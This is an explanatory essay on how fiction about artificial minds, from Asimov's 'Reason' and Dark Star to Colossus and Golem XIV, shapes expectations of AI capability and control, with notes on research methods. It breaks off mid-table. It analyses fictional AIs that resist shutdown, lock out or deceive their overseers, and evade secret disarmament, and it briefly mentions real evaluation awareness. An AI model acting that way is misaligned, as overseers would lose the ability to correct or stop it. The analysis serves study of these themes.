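# How fiction about artificial minds shapes what people expect of AI

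## What does it mean to say that stories shape what people expect of AI?

In fiction about artificial minds, a made thing such as a robot, a computer or a program thinks for itself. Such fiction is much older than the computer. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an article about a research project on these stories, starts with the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus forges women of gold to help him move around his workshop. Some centuries later, Apollonius Rhodius wrote about Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial servants rise up against their masters. For most of this history, nobody could examine a working thinking machine, so people who wondered about them had little to rely on except stories.

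To say that these stories shape what people expect of artificial intelligence (AI) is to say that people would expect something different if they had met different stories. This causal claim is stronger than saying that films and public fears look alike. The expectations concern both capability, meaning what machines can do or soon will, and control, meaning whether people will be able to direct a machine, correct it or switch it off. Neither claim describes what real systems do, which may differ from both what films depict and what audiences expect.

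### Descartes's doubt and the simulated world

Some of the best-known stories put a mind in a position that Descartes described as his own in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He wanted a belief he could not be wrong about, so he used a method now called Cartesian doubt, rejecting every belief that could be false to see whether anything remained. Any reason to doubt a belief was enough to reject it, even without proof that it was false. He questioned the sources of his beliefs because a reason to doubt a source was also a reason to doubt every belief that depended on it.

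Descartes first doubts his senses. A tower that looks round from far away turns out to be square, and he thinks it prudent never to trust completely what has deceived him even once. This only casts doubt on beliefs about small or distant things, but he can also doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a sheet of paper. He has dreamed exactly that while lying undressed in bed, and he knows of no certain sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. Even dreams leave arithmetic alone, since two and three make five whether he is awake or not. So he supposes that an all-powerful God could have made him go wrong every time he adds. Because God is supposed to be good, Descartes instead imagines a malicious demon who uses all his power to deceive him about the sky, the earth and his own body.

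Descartes can be certain of one belief even if a demon is deceiving him. He must exist to be deceived, so "I am, I exist" is true every time he says or thinks it. This guarantee lasts only while he is thinking, and all he knows about himself is that he is a thing that thinks, which for him includes doubting, willing, imagining and perceiving. He still can't be sure that he has hands or that anyone else exists.

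Descartes needs God to justify believing in the outside world again. He argues that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. He has the idea of an infinite being, but his doubting shows that he is finite, so he cannot be the source of that idea. An infinite being must therefore exist and be its source. Sensations also reach him without his consent, so something other than himself produces them. He has a strong natural tendency to believe that bodies produce them, and no means of finding out if something else does. If something else did, God would be a deceiver for making him this way. God is not a deceiver, so bodies exist, though perhaps not quite as the senses present them.

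Far fewer philosophers accept this second half than the first. Antoine Arnauld, one of the earliest critics, called it circular because Descartes relies on God to guarantee whatever he perceives clearly, yet proves God's existence from premises he accepts only because he perceives them clearly. Without the proof, the thinker knows only that he exists and has experiences of unknown origin. Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" puts a robot in roughly this position, and the robot then uses the principle about the more and the less perfect against the people who claim to have built it.

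A computer can play the role of Descartes's demon. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003), an essay for the official website of the film *The Matrix*, considers a mind that receives all its inputs from a computer simulation of a world and sends all its outputs back there. Neo, the film's hero, thinks he lives in a city in 1999, but his body is somewhere else, around the year 2199, and machines simulate the city. If his inputs are consistent enough, he cannot test whether he is in a simulation, because any instrument he uses is part of it too. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, accepts that he cannot rule out being in the same position.

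Chalmers disputes that such a mind would be massively deceived. He analyzes the hypothesis that it has been in the simulation all its life as three combined claims: beings outside our space and time created the physical world, physical processes ultimately consist of computation, and our minds sit outside physical space while interacting with it. All three may be false, but none implies that there are no tables, since a table can be made of bits much as it can be made of atoms. He says the same about the demon, who has in effect made a world if he has to work out an entire one in his head to decide what his victim should see. The length of the stay matters, because someone whom a scientist connected yesterday, and who now believes he is in a Las Vegas casino, is wrong. His words still refer to the Las Vegas outside the simulation.

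So Chalmers doesn't need Descartes's good God, only the assumption that the regularities in experience have some explanation. This is a gain, but it protects beliefs about ordinary objects better than beliefs about one's own situation. The mind in the simulation would still not know who was running the simulation, why, or whether they were about to stop. Chalmers concedes that it would lack a lot of knowledge, and in his later work *The Simulation Hypothesis* he still holds both that the objects in a simulation are real and that we cannot know we are not in one.

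Neo at least has a brain outside the machine. An artificial mind might have nothing outside, if the same computer runs both the mind and its surroundings. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from minds of this kind. He assumes that a computer running the right processes in enough detail would be conscious, which he calls widely accepted but "not entirely uncontroversial", and then he counts. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to reach technological maturity, *i* the fraction of those that take an interest in simulating their ancestors, and *n* the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

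share = (*p* × *i* × *n*) / (*p* × *i* × *n* + 1)

If *p* and *i* are each one in a hundred and *n* is a million, the product is 100 and the share is 100/101, about 99%. Bostrom expects *n* to be enormous, because he estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could run the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. With *n* that large, the share can be small only if *p* or *i* is close to zero. His conclusion, which people often misreport, is that either almost no civilisation gets that far, or almost none that does cares to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one, and he does not say which.

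### Hopes, fears and control

Doubt about reality is one theme among many. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The fiction they cite ranges from the *Argonautica* and *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator* and the television series *Westworld*. They also cite non-fiction, including forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a well-known warning in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Including non-fiction makes sense for a study of expectations, because a reader can pick up the same idea from a forecast or a film.

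| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity along the way |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Cave and Dihal argue that control mediates between the two columns. Work is the clearest example. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), which they cite, robots meant to serve people and keep them from harm do all the work, but they also forbid anything that might hurt anyone, which includes nearly everything people do. The robots are as capable as they would be in a happy version of the story, but people can no longer stop them. Similarly, an army of machines gives dominance to whoever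 commands it only as long as it obeys.

The scheme fits some pairs better than others. Two people can drift apart because each prefers a machine's company, even if both have perfect control of their machines throughout. With dominance, it also matters who has control, because one side fears what the other hopes for, even before any machine rebels. The four pairs are themes drawn from 300 works. They don't measure how common each theme is, and a different 300 might give a different list. Press coverage of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol hints at this. In one study, Chinese newspapers presented the program as a threat less often than American ones, and the researchers attributed this partly to the absence of an apocalyptic AI tradition in Chinese fiction.

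Cave and Dihal also argue that such perceptions, even when far removed from the actual technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. That is plausible, but they did not measure this influence. The Royal Society report on AI narratives, which draws on discussions at four workshops in Cambridge and London in 2017 and 2018, makes a similar argument, also without measuring the influence. Experts' agreement that stories matter is a reason to look for the effect, but to find it, researchers need an idea of how it would work.

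### How a story could change a belief

Researchers on media influence have several candidates, and they predict different things.

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media makes people see the world as more like what the media show. In the classic example, a person who watches murders on television every evening for years may come to think murder is more common than it is. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that fiction shapes expectations slowly, that the effect grows with the amount of viewing, and that no single film makes much difference.

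Priming is a short-lived effect in which a recent reminder changes how someone answers a question. People asked about military robots just after a mention of *The Terminator* may answer more pessimistically, then give their usual answer a week later. Their underlying opinion may not have changed.

Transportation is the degree to which a reader or viewer is absorbed in a story. The hypothesis is that absorbed people dispute a story less, so the same film should change an absorbed viewer's beliefs more than a bored viewer's, whatever either thought of its science.

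A story can also supply a ready-made frame, a way of deciding what a new thing is an example of. Most people have no settled view on questions such as how an AI laboratory should test its systems. Someone who sees that question as a case of "Pandora's box" will weigh different considerations from someone who sees it as a case of "progress", even if both know the same facts. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research on the social effects of fictional AI and robots, reports that researchers have tested these two frames on the public.

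A rival explanation is that people choose stories that suit the views they already hold. Someone who distrusts technology may enjoy films in which technology goes wrong. People may also refer to films to explain what they think. Pintér describes British focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology in which participants often brought up science fiction, but as a joke, a metaphor or a quick way of expressing convictions they already had. A person who says "it'll be like *The Terminator*" may be reporting where the belief came from, or just choosing a phrase that everyone will understand.

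### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Suppose a survey asks 200 people whether they watch films about robot uprisings and whether they worry about losing control of AI. Of the 100 who watch, 60 worry. Of the 100 who don't, 40 worry. Watching and worrying are clearly correlated, but there are at least three possible explanations. The films may have frightened 20 people who would otherwise be calm. People may have formed their views years ago, with those who worry choosing to watch more of these films. Or something else, such as a job in software, may lead people both to watch and to worry. The 200 answers would be the same in all three cases, so the researcher can't tell from them which explanation is true. Comparing only people with the same job would rule out jobs as the explanation, but this method works only for things the survey asked about. Asking the same people again a year later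 helps to show whether the films or the fear came first, but something else could still have caused both.

Now suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of another 200 people to decide whether they watch an uprising film or a film of the same length with no machines in it. The toss doesn't depend on anyone's job, taste or prior opinions, so the two groups should start out much alike. If 60 people in the first group worry afterwards and 40 in the second, either the film caused the difference or chance put more worriers in one group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 such experiments.

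A study needs a comparison to show that stories changed what people expect, and some studies that look like experiments lack one. Pintér criticizes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article and then answered questions about the future of machines. The study did not establish what the students had thought beforehand, so their answers can't show that the films changed anything.

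Randomised experiments test some mechanisms much better than others. Showing people one film and giving them a questionnaire straight afterwards is an excellent test of priming. To detect a lasting change, researchers have to question the participants again weeks later, which costs money and means that some drop out. Cultivation is even harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of television, and finding an effect right after one film, or finding none, would neither confirm nor refute it. Survey correlations, such as the one Pintér reports between watching science fiction and fearing robots and AI, may therefore be the only available evidence about long exposure, though they are weak evidence about cause.

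### Stories as training material

Stories about AI may now influence AI systems as well as people. In the Cambridge article on AI narratives, Sarah Dillon, one of the project's leaders, asked "Who is telling AI its narratives?" That question can now be taken literally because of how language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and agents, are trained. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text by processing a very large body of it, including stories about rebellious machines. Whether those stories make misaligned behaviour more likely, meaning action by an AI system against the intentions of the people responsible for it, is another causal question. The logic of the coin toss applies here too, with the practical advantage that researchers can train two identical copies of a model on different stories, compare what they do, and repeat the training to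 see how much of the difference was luck.

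## What happens in fiction when a machine doubts that its world is real?

In most of the best-known stories, a machine that doubts its world stops taking orders from people. Its behavior then depends on the purpose its builders gave it and on who controls what it perceives. The earliest of these stories is Isaac Asimov's "Reason", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1941 and later collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950).

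### QT-1's argument in "Reason"

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, run a space station that gathers energy from the Sun and beams it to Earth and other planets. They have just assembled QT-1, the first robot that might run such a station without people. His memory goes back one week. Powell tells him who put him together, then shows him the stars through a window and points out Earth, where three billion people live. QT-1 sees a black material with bright dots on it, and he knows the station sends beams to some of the dots. He finds the rest implausible and goes away to work out the truth for himself.

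So far he has a point. He has never been outside the station, and two people are asking him to believe in an enormous universe on their word. But having good grounds to suspend judgement doesn't give him grounds to believe something else, and two days later he does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I exist, because I think.
2. Something caused me to exist.
3. No being can create another being superior to itself.
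4. I am superior to people. They are soft, they get their energy from the inefficient oxidation of food, and they regularly fall into a coma. I am made of strong metal, use electricity with almost perfect efficiency and am always conscious.
5. So people did not create me.
6. My creator must be more powerful than I am, and the only candidate is the thing that everyone on the station serves, the energy converter.

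QT-1 calls the converter the Master. He says the Master made humans first because they were easiest to form, then simple robots, and finally QT-1 himself to replace the last humans. This fits everything Powell has told him about the station's history, in which robots did take over from people, and differs only in the explanation.

Powell groans that he has met "a robot Descartes". The first step is Descartes's, and the third resembles his principle that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. But QT-1 doubts much less than Descartes did. He questions what people tell him but never doubts that the people, the station and the converter exist, and his fourth step depends entirely on what he has seen of two men and a sandwich. When a telescope later causes him trouble, he says the senses are no match for reason, a standard that would also rule out the observations behind his fourth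 step.

QT-1 also means something different by "superior". Descartes was comparing an infinite being with a finite one, and his principle doesn't make a steel finger more real than a finger of flesh. QT-1 means strength and efficiency, and in that sense his third step is false, since people who can't lift a ton build cranes that can. He calls the principle self-evident and never examines it.

The biggest difference is that Descartes needed a God who was not a deceiver before he could trust his senses again, whereas QT-1's Master is a deceiver. The Master has given humans false ideas about distant worlds because, QT-1 says, their minds are too coarse for the truth. A creator willing to deceive people could also deceive a robot, for instance by making a false principle seem self-evident. QT-1 exempts himself because he is a reasoning being, but whether he reasons well is the point in dispute.

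### Why the engineers cannot persuade him

Powell and Donovan try hard, and QT-1 has an answer each time.

| What the engineers offer | What QT-1 replies |
|---|---|
| Through a telescope, some of the dots become disks | The instrument magnifies them to help aim the beams |
| The telescope also reveals stars that nobody can see without it | This is an optical illusion and not worth explaining |
| Their account explains what the beams are for | The Master has his own purposes, which nobody should probe |
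| They assemble a working robot in front of him | They only put together parts that the Master had made |
| The books in the library explain everything | The Master made the books for people, who need a story |

QT-1's reply about the assembled robot is quite good. The engineers did use ready-made parts, and the hardest part to make, the brain, came out of a sealed container. Anyone watching would learn only that two men can put a robot together, not that there is a factory on Earth. His reply about the extra stars is poor, because he discards an observation he can't explain. And once he allows the Master unknown purposes, his theory can explain anything the engineers show him, so it doesn't predict anything.

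QT-1 can inspect only what is on board the station, and he says the Master arranged it all. A trip to Earth would settle the matter. Powell relies on that test himself when Donovan begins to wonder whether the robot might be right, telling him they'll find out whether Earth exists when the relief ship comes. But nobody offers to take QT-1 on the ship. *Asimov's "Reason"* (1997), a literary essay, blames the robot's mistake on these confined surroundings, and that seems at least half right. The engineers live in the same station and look through the same telescope, but they remember being somewhere else.

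In "Reason", Powell says that logic can prove anything if you pick the right postulates, and that he and Donovan have theirs while the robot has his. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a UNC Charlotte teaching page, uses the story to contrast a robot who deduces from assumptions with engineers who rely on observation. A footnote adds that, across the whole book, one could call the engineers rationalists too, because they diagnose misbehaving robots by deduction from rules they take for granted. Powell reasons this way at the end of the story.

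### Why he does his job perfectly

QT-1 converts the station's other robots to his religion. After Donovan spits at one of the machines, the robots lock him and Powell out of the control room, just as an electron storm is about to hit the beam that supplies Earth. If the beam strays by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it could burn hundreds of square miles. The two men watch from a window for hours. Then QT-1 brings them the day's readings, and Powell sees that the robot kept the beam on target to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. QT-1 doesn't understand why they are so pleased. He doesn't believe in a receiving station, and says he merely kept all the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished.

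Powell offers Donovan two explanations. One is that the robot follows instruments and graphs, which is all the two men ever followed. Whoever designed the station made sure that steady dials meant a steady beam, so anyone who keeps the dials steady protects Earth, whatever they think they are doing.

The other explanation is the Three Laws of Robotics, rules that the manufacturer builds into every robot's brain. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First. Powell reasons that the First Law makes QT-1 keep people away from the controls, "whether he knows it or not", because he can hold the beam steadier than they can. Asimov first spelled out the laws in "Runaround", published in March 1942, so he probably added this explanation when he prepared "Reason" for the book.

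The First Law is a weaker explanation for QT-1's steady beam than his attention to the dials. A rule about people on Earth can only guide a robot if some part of the robot keeps track of them, so a hidden part of QT-1 would have to know what he denies. The First Law also seems to have oddly little effect at the end of the story, when QT-1 believes that the departing engineers are going to their "dissolution" and is sorry, but lets them go. His attention to the dials explains the steady beam just as well, without assuming any hidden knowledge.

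Either way, the robot does its job correctly while believing something false. Powell concludes that if the robot can handle the station, it makes no difference what he believes, and he even proposes sending new QT robots to learn the cult from the prophet before they take over other stations. But Powell never stops believing in Earth, and the first thing he asks the man who relieves him is how Earth is doing. He has only decided that the robot's opinion of Earth doesn't affect the beam. *Asimov's "Reason"* goes too far in concluding that Powell now finds the robot's reality as valid as his own.

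Even this more modest conclusion depends on the dials. Suppose the receiving station on Earth caught fire, and its crew radioed a request to shut off the beam. An engineer would do it at once, but QT-1, who doesn't believe Earth exists, would keep the beam aimed precisely at the burning station. A true belief about what the dials are for is useful mostly in situations their designer didn't foresee, and we can infer little about those from one storm that the dials handled.

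The engineers had also lost the ability to stop QT-1 before they found out that he was reliable. They had no control over him during the storm, and the story ends happily because they turned out not to need it.

### The bomb in *Dark Star*

In John Carpenter's comedy *Dark Star* (1974), a machine reasons in almost the same way and kills people. Four bored astronauts destroy unstable planets with bombs that can think and talk. According to the encyclopedia article *Dark Star (film)*, Bomb #20 twice comes out of the bomb bay by mistake, and the ship's computer talks it back in. Then a laser accident damages both the computer and the release mechanism, and the bomb is now counting down while still attached to the ship.

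Lieutenant Doolittle asks his commander for advice. The commander is dead, but the crew keep him frozen and he can still talk a little. Screen Slate's *Dark Star* traces this idea to Philip K. Dick's novel *Ubik*. The commander suggests teaching the bomb phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies experience as it appears and sets aside whether anything outside corresponds to it.

Doolittle puts on a spacesuit, floats out to the bomb and asks how it knows that it exists. In the dialogue quoted on IMDb, the bomb first says that this is intuitively obvious. When Doolittle asks for evidence, it quotes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and says it knows about everything else through its sensors. Doolittle points out that its sensors give it only a stream of electrical signals, so it can't prove that the order to explode was real. He adds that it can explode only once and wouldn't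 want to do so based on false data. The bomb can't answer this and goes back into the bay to think it over.

This works for a few minutes, but Doolittle has given the bomb a reason to distrust every signal, including an order to disarm. When another crewman, Pinback, gives that order, the bomb calls him false data and ignores him. It has concluded that nothing exists except itself. Its last speech, which Movie Mistakes' *Dark Star* transcribes, retells the opening of Genesis with the bomb in God's place. It finds itself alone in the darkness, says "Let there be light", and explodes.

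The bomb in *Dark Star* never doubts its purpose, which didn't reach it through its sensors as orders do. If it doubted that too, it would have no more reason to explode than to wait. QT-1, the robot in Asimov's "Reason", also stops listening to people but goes on serving the converter. Once doubt has cut both machines off from human instructions, they act on the purposes they still have, so QT-1 keeps the dials steady and the bomb blows up. Powell didn't need to care what his robot believed because its remaining purpose happened to suit him.

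The bomb also concludes that nobody else exists because it has no proof that anyone does, a mistake Descartes avoided. If it had stayed uncertain, Doolittle's point that it could explode only once would still have given it a reason to wait, since it could always explode later.

### Worlds that control the minds inside them

QT-1 and the bomb misinterpret real surroundings. In other stories, the surroundings are artificial, so whoever runs them can influence a mind without giving it orders.

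An early example is a story from around 1960 by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which the space traveller Ijon Tichy visits the laboratory of a Professor Corcoran. The professor shows him a row of iron boxes, each containing an electronic brain. Instead of eyes and ears, the brains have wires running to a large drum that turns slowly in the corner. Tapes inside the drum hold the electrical signals for everything a person might see, hear, taste or touch in a full life. One brain believes it is a girl of seventeen, in love with a young man who will ruin her life. Another believes it is a scientist who is going blind just as he completes his theory of gravitation. Their decisions affect what they experience. If the scientist decides to leave his garden and talk to someone, the pickup moves to a different tape. Chance chooses for him only when he is passive.

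The scientist can measure whatever he likes, but his telescope and the stars are both on the tapes. Corcoran says that to notice the box, he would have to stop thinking with his own brain. One box on a higher shelf has noticed anyway. He is obsessed with faults in his world. He explains telepathy as a short circuit between the wires of two boxes, premonitions as a pickup that has slipped onto a tape of later events, and déjà vu as a jammed selector. He correctly concludes that he is an iron box in a dusty old laboratory, and the people around him will soon put him in an asylum for saying so.

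But his evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. Bad wiring would produce strange events, but a faulty memory can produce at least some of them in a real world. Corcoran reasons about himself the same way. As a child he began to doubt the world when things weren't where he had left them, and he suspects that he too is on somebody's shelf.

Jarzębski (1986), in *Stanislaw Lem's Star Diaries*, finds in this story the idea that people can know themselves only by repeating the act of creation and building a reality absolutely separate from their own. The separation is not quite absolute, because an ant that gets into the drum can cause a miracle inside, and such accidents are the madman's only clues. Corcoran never causes them on purpose. He also gives no orders, so the madman's doubt can't lead to disobedience, and Corcoran has no need to silence him. Lem described more direct control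 in another story, extracted on lem.pl as *A Kingdom in the Box*, in which the inventor Trurl builds a miniature kingdom with knobs for issuing edicts so that a monarch can feel at home again.

Koczanowicz (2001), in *Life As Simulacrum*, connects Lem's interest in simulation with Poland's communist government, which created an artificial reality through the media and propaganda. As a schoolboy he read Lem's stories mainly as satire on communism, but he later came to think the ideas went deeper. The comparison helps explain how a made world can be a means of control, since people who can't find out that things are different elsewhere have less reason to object. It is imperfect, though, because a government wants a great deal from its citizens, unlike Corcoran, who wants nothing from his boxes.

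In *Simulacron-3* (1964), by the American novelist Daniel Galouye, a company simulates an entire city so that it can test products and policies on the inhabitants instead of polling real people. This works only while the inhabitants think their city is real, because a man who knows he is part of a marketing study no longer chooses soap as a customer would. Researchers have a similar worry about evaluation awareness, which is a real AI system's recognition that it is being tested. The station in "Reason" would run just as well if the robot believed the engineers, but Galouye's company needs the inhabitants to hold a false belief, so it has to remove anyone who stops believing it.

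Douglas Hall, the narrator, helps to run the simulator and gradually discovers that he lives in one. A colleague vanishes, and nobody else remembers him. When Hall drives out of town, the road stops at blackness until the landscape fills in. This is much better evidence than déjà vu, although Hall also considers that he may be going mad. His doubt makes him a danger to the operator in the world above, who tries to get rid of him, and Hall survives by taking over the operator's body. He accepts the world he arrives in as the real one, but he can't prove that it isn't a simulation too. Two films retell his story, Rainer Werner Fassbinder's *World on a Wire* (1973) and *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999).

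Professor Moriarty, who appears in two episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, finds out much more easily. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the crew of a starship act out a Sherlock Holmes mystery on the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. Engineer Geordi La Forge asks the computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data, the ship's android, and it creates a Moriarty with a mind of his own. He watches the crew call up the holodeck's controls, does the same, and learns that there is a ship outside. After that he no longer wants to play the villain of a detective story. He takes a hostage and interferes with the ship, but then gives up control of it and asks Captain Jean-Luc Picard to let him go on existing. Picard has his program stored until someone can find a way for him to leave the holodeck.

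In "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), Moriarty, tired of waiting, traps Picard and Data in a simulation of their own ship. There he appears to walk out of the holodeck by sheer force of mind, quoting Descartes, and tricks Picard into revealing the codes that control the real ship. Data realizes they are in a simulation when he sees the simulated La Forge use the wrong hand. Picard then traps Moriarty in a second simulation, in which Moriarty and the woman he loves fly away in a shuttle. Believing he has got what he wanted, Moriarty gives back the real ship.

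Data can recognize the simulated ship because he knows the real one. Moriarty has never been in a real shuttle or seen a real star, so he has nothing to compare the simulation with. The crew need to deceive him only until he gives up the ship. They then move his program into a small separate device, where he could do nothing even if he discovered the truth. The isolation now protects the crew, and his false belief only keeps him happy. One crewman, uneasy that he might be in a simulation himself, orders the computer to end the program. Nothing happens, but this doesn't settle the question, because a simulation could ignore the order.

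In Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), the robots in a Wild West theme park start killing the guests after a malfunction spreads, but they don't question whether their world is real. In the television series, which began in 2016, the robots, called hosts, believe that they are living in the Old West. The park's staff erase the hosts' memories after each violent storyline and have made them overlook evidence of the outside world. When Dolores, a rancher's daughter, looks at a photograph of a woman in a modern city, she says that it doesn't look like anything to her. Corcoran controls what reaches his boxes, but the park's staff also control what a host can make of it, so even excellent evidence may be useless.

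The method sometimes fails. The same photograph does disturb the host who plays Dolores's father, and the staff take him out of service. Maeve, who runs the brothel, finds that she has repeatedly drawn the same masked figure without remembering it, then has a bullet cut out of her body that proves she has been shot before. She later wakes up in the repair workshop and makes two technicians change her settings. She believes she is rebelling until a colleague of the park's founder reads her code and tells her that someone programmed her to escape. Her situation is roughly the reverse of that of QT-1, who does exactly the job people built him for while believing he has stopped serving them. She then gets off the train that would take her out of the park and goes back to look for her daughter, which was not in the part of the script read out to her.

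*The Matrix* (1999) reverses the roles, with machines running the simulation and people living inside it. The machines draw power from human bodies and use a simulated city to keep the people's minds occupied. Small faults are visible from the inside, such as a cat that walks past twice when the machines change something, but Neo becomes certain only when rebels pull him out. He then fights the machines. Cypher, another freed man, is so tired of the real world that he betrays his friends in return for a promise that the machines will put him back and let him forget. Agent Smith, an artificial mind that polices the simulation, has no doubt that the city is false, and he hates being there. He takes out the earpiece that connects him to the other agents before telling a prisoner how badly he wants to leave.

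## What do stories of godlike machines suggest about AI capability?

Most of the famous stories suggest that a machine that knows enough can do almost anything, and that people will realise this too late to stop it. In five well-known works from 1954 to 1981, the machine knows more than everyone else put together, whereas QT-1 and the brains in Professor Corcoran's boxes knew only what their surroundings showed them. The authors disagree about where the machine's power comes from, and one of them, Stanisław Lem, doubts that such a machine would care about ruling people.

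### Brown and Asimov

In Fredric Brown's very short story *Answer* (1954), an engineer called Dwar Ev connects the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one. A colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God, and it replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev jumps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses it shut.

In Fredric Brown's "Answer", the machine claims to be a god before anyone has thought of worshipping it, and people lose control of it within seconds of turning it on. Brown's only explanation for its power is that it combines all the knowledge of all the galaxies. The joke works because readers don't stop to ask how the machine produces lightning. Knowing how lightning works isn't enough to produce it, and nobody in the story has given the machine any equipment for doing so.

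Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) has a similar plot that spans ten trillion years. In 2061, two drunk technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone can reverse entropy, the universe's loss of usable energy. They ask Multivac, a computer miles long, which replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. People ask its successors the same question and always get the same reply. Eventually the stars go out and the last human mind merges with the machine, now called AC. It works out the answer when nobody is left to hear it, so it demonstrates it instead, saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!", the same words the bomb in *Dark Star* speaks before exploding.

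In Asimov's "The Last Question", the computer AC speaks God's line, "Let there be light", but it never calls itself a god or seizes power. In 2061, its predecessor Multivac already adjusts and corrects itself because people can't do so quickly or well enough. Its attendants only feed it data and translate its answers. Much later, each machine spends a million years or more gathering the data it needs to design a better one, and no living person has had any part in the work. AC remains helpful throughout. When the merged minds of humanity tell it to collect more data, it says that it will, and that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years. They can still give it instructions, but they couldn't correct it if it made a mistake.

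AC's help also has side effects. After it finds a cure for old age, one character complains that the cure has undone all of AC's other solutions, because the population now doubles every ten years.

### Colossus and AM

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer to control America's nuclear weapons so that no human error can start a war. In the film, Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and contacts it. When the two governments cut the connection, Colossus searches for another route, then uses its missiles to force them to restore the link. The two computers become one system, which orders executions and keeps Forbin under surveillance. Engineers try to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and detonates warheads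 in their silos.

Colossus can take over the world without inventing anything because its builders gave it the missiles. They also made it impregnable so that an enemy couldn't disable it, and the same defences keep Forbin out. Its intelligence matters mainly because it lets Colossus see through people's tricks, and a much stupider machine with the same weapons and orders would also be dangerous. Of the five, Jones and Sargent come closest to explaining how a clever machine could come to rule people, and their explanation depends heavily on what people handed over to it.

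Colossus doesn't claim to be a god either. When the director of the CIA calls it a persistent devil, the President tells him not to personalise it, because "the next stop is deification." In its final speech, Colossus promises to end famine and disease, threatens death to anyone who disobeys, and predicts that people will come to love it. Forbin answers, "Never!" In Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sect worships the machine.

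Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also begins with military computers. In *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), Ower describes how American, Russian and Chinese networks from a third world war become conscious once they are sophisticated enough, merge into a machine called AM and destroy humanity. AM keeps five people alive inside itself to torture them. Its name once stood for Allied Mastercomputer, but one prisoner connects it with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits don't have enough room to express its hatred.

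AM can keep its prisoners alive indefinitely and has turned one of them, a brilliant scientist, into something half ape. As in "Answer", the reader never learns how a computer does such things. Its victims find it godlike, and Ted, the narrator, says he sometimes thinks of it as God. Ower points out that its powers only *seem* to the prisoners to match God's. AM can't bring back the dead, so death puts the prisoners beyond its control. Ted and a woman called Ellen kill the other three to end their suffering, then Ted kills her before AM can react. AM turns him into a blob of jelly that can't scream or kill itself.

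### Golem XIV

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the whole book in 1981. It is written as an edition of lectures by a computer, with a foreword and an afterword by invented scholars. In the story, the Pentagon has spent decades developing machines to plan its wars. Golem XIV, the fourteenth in its series, becomes much more intelligent than any human being, finds that its military task lacks logical consistency, and loses interest in it. It prefers to talk about evolution and humanity's modest place in it. Golem delays its own development so that people can still follow what it says, but eventually it stops speaking to them. The writer of the afterword doesn't know why.

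Golem is more intelligent than Colossus and much less interested in people's affairs. Lem said that while writing Golem's lectures, he came to think a mind can exist without a human personality. Golem says that simulating a personality would only constrain it. If ambition, vanity and resentment belong to the personality, a machine could be more intelligent than anyone without wanting to rule people. Lem added that readers should take Golem's departure from humanity as tongue-in-cheek, so he wasn't predicting that intelligent machines will leave us alone.

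Brown shows his machine's power by having it strike a man with lightning, while Lem shows the power of his machine, Golem, through ideas that people can't follow. Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, which in English also includes Golem's lectures, contains a mock encyclopedia with an entry on the "Golem paradox". Only a small part of the paradox has been translated, and a leading mathematician believes that it is a paradox only to humans, not to Golem. Golem says that another military computer, Honest Annie, is as far beyond it as it is beyond us.

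The Pentagon has still lost control of Golem, in that it can no longer direct the machine it paid for. This causes much less trouble than losing control of Colossus, because Golem has no interest in using missiles.

But Lem also seems to assume that greater intelligence changes a machine's goals, since Golem gives up its task because it understands the task's flaws. Colossus becomes very intelligent too, yet keeps trying to prevent war, as its builders intended. Neither author gives much of an argument for his version. The purpose people give a machine hardly matters if the machine will outgrow it, as Golem does, but a badly chosen purpose could be a disaster if the machine keeps it, as Colossus does.

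### Four assumptions about capability

| | How many machines? | When does it awaken? | How does knowledge become power? | Why doesn't anyone switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | One, made from billions | As soon as it is on | No explanation | Lightning fuses the switch |
| "The Last Question" | Many for a time, then one | No particular moment | Slowly, by collecting data | Nobody wants to |
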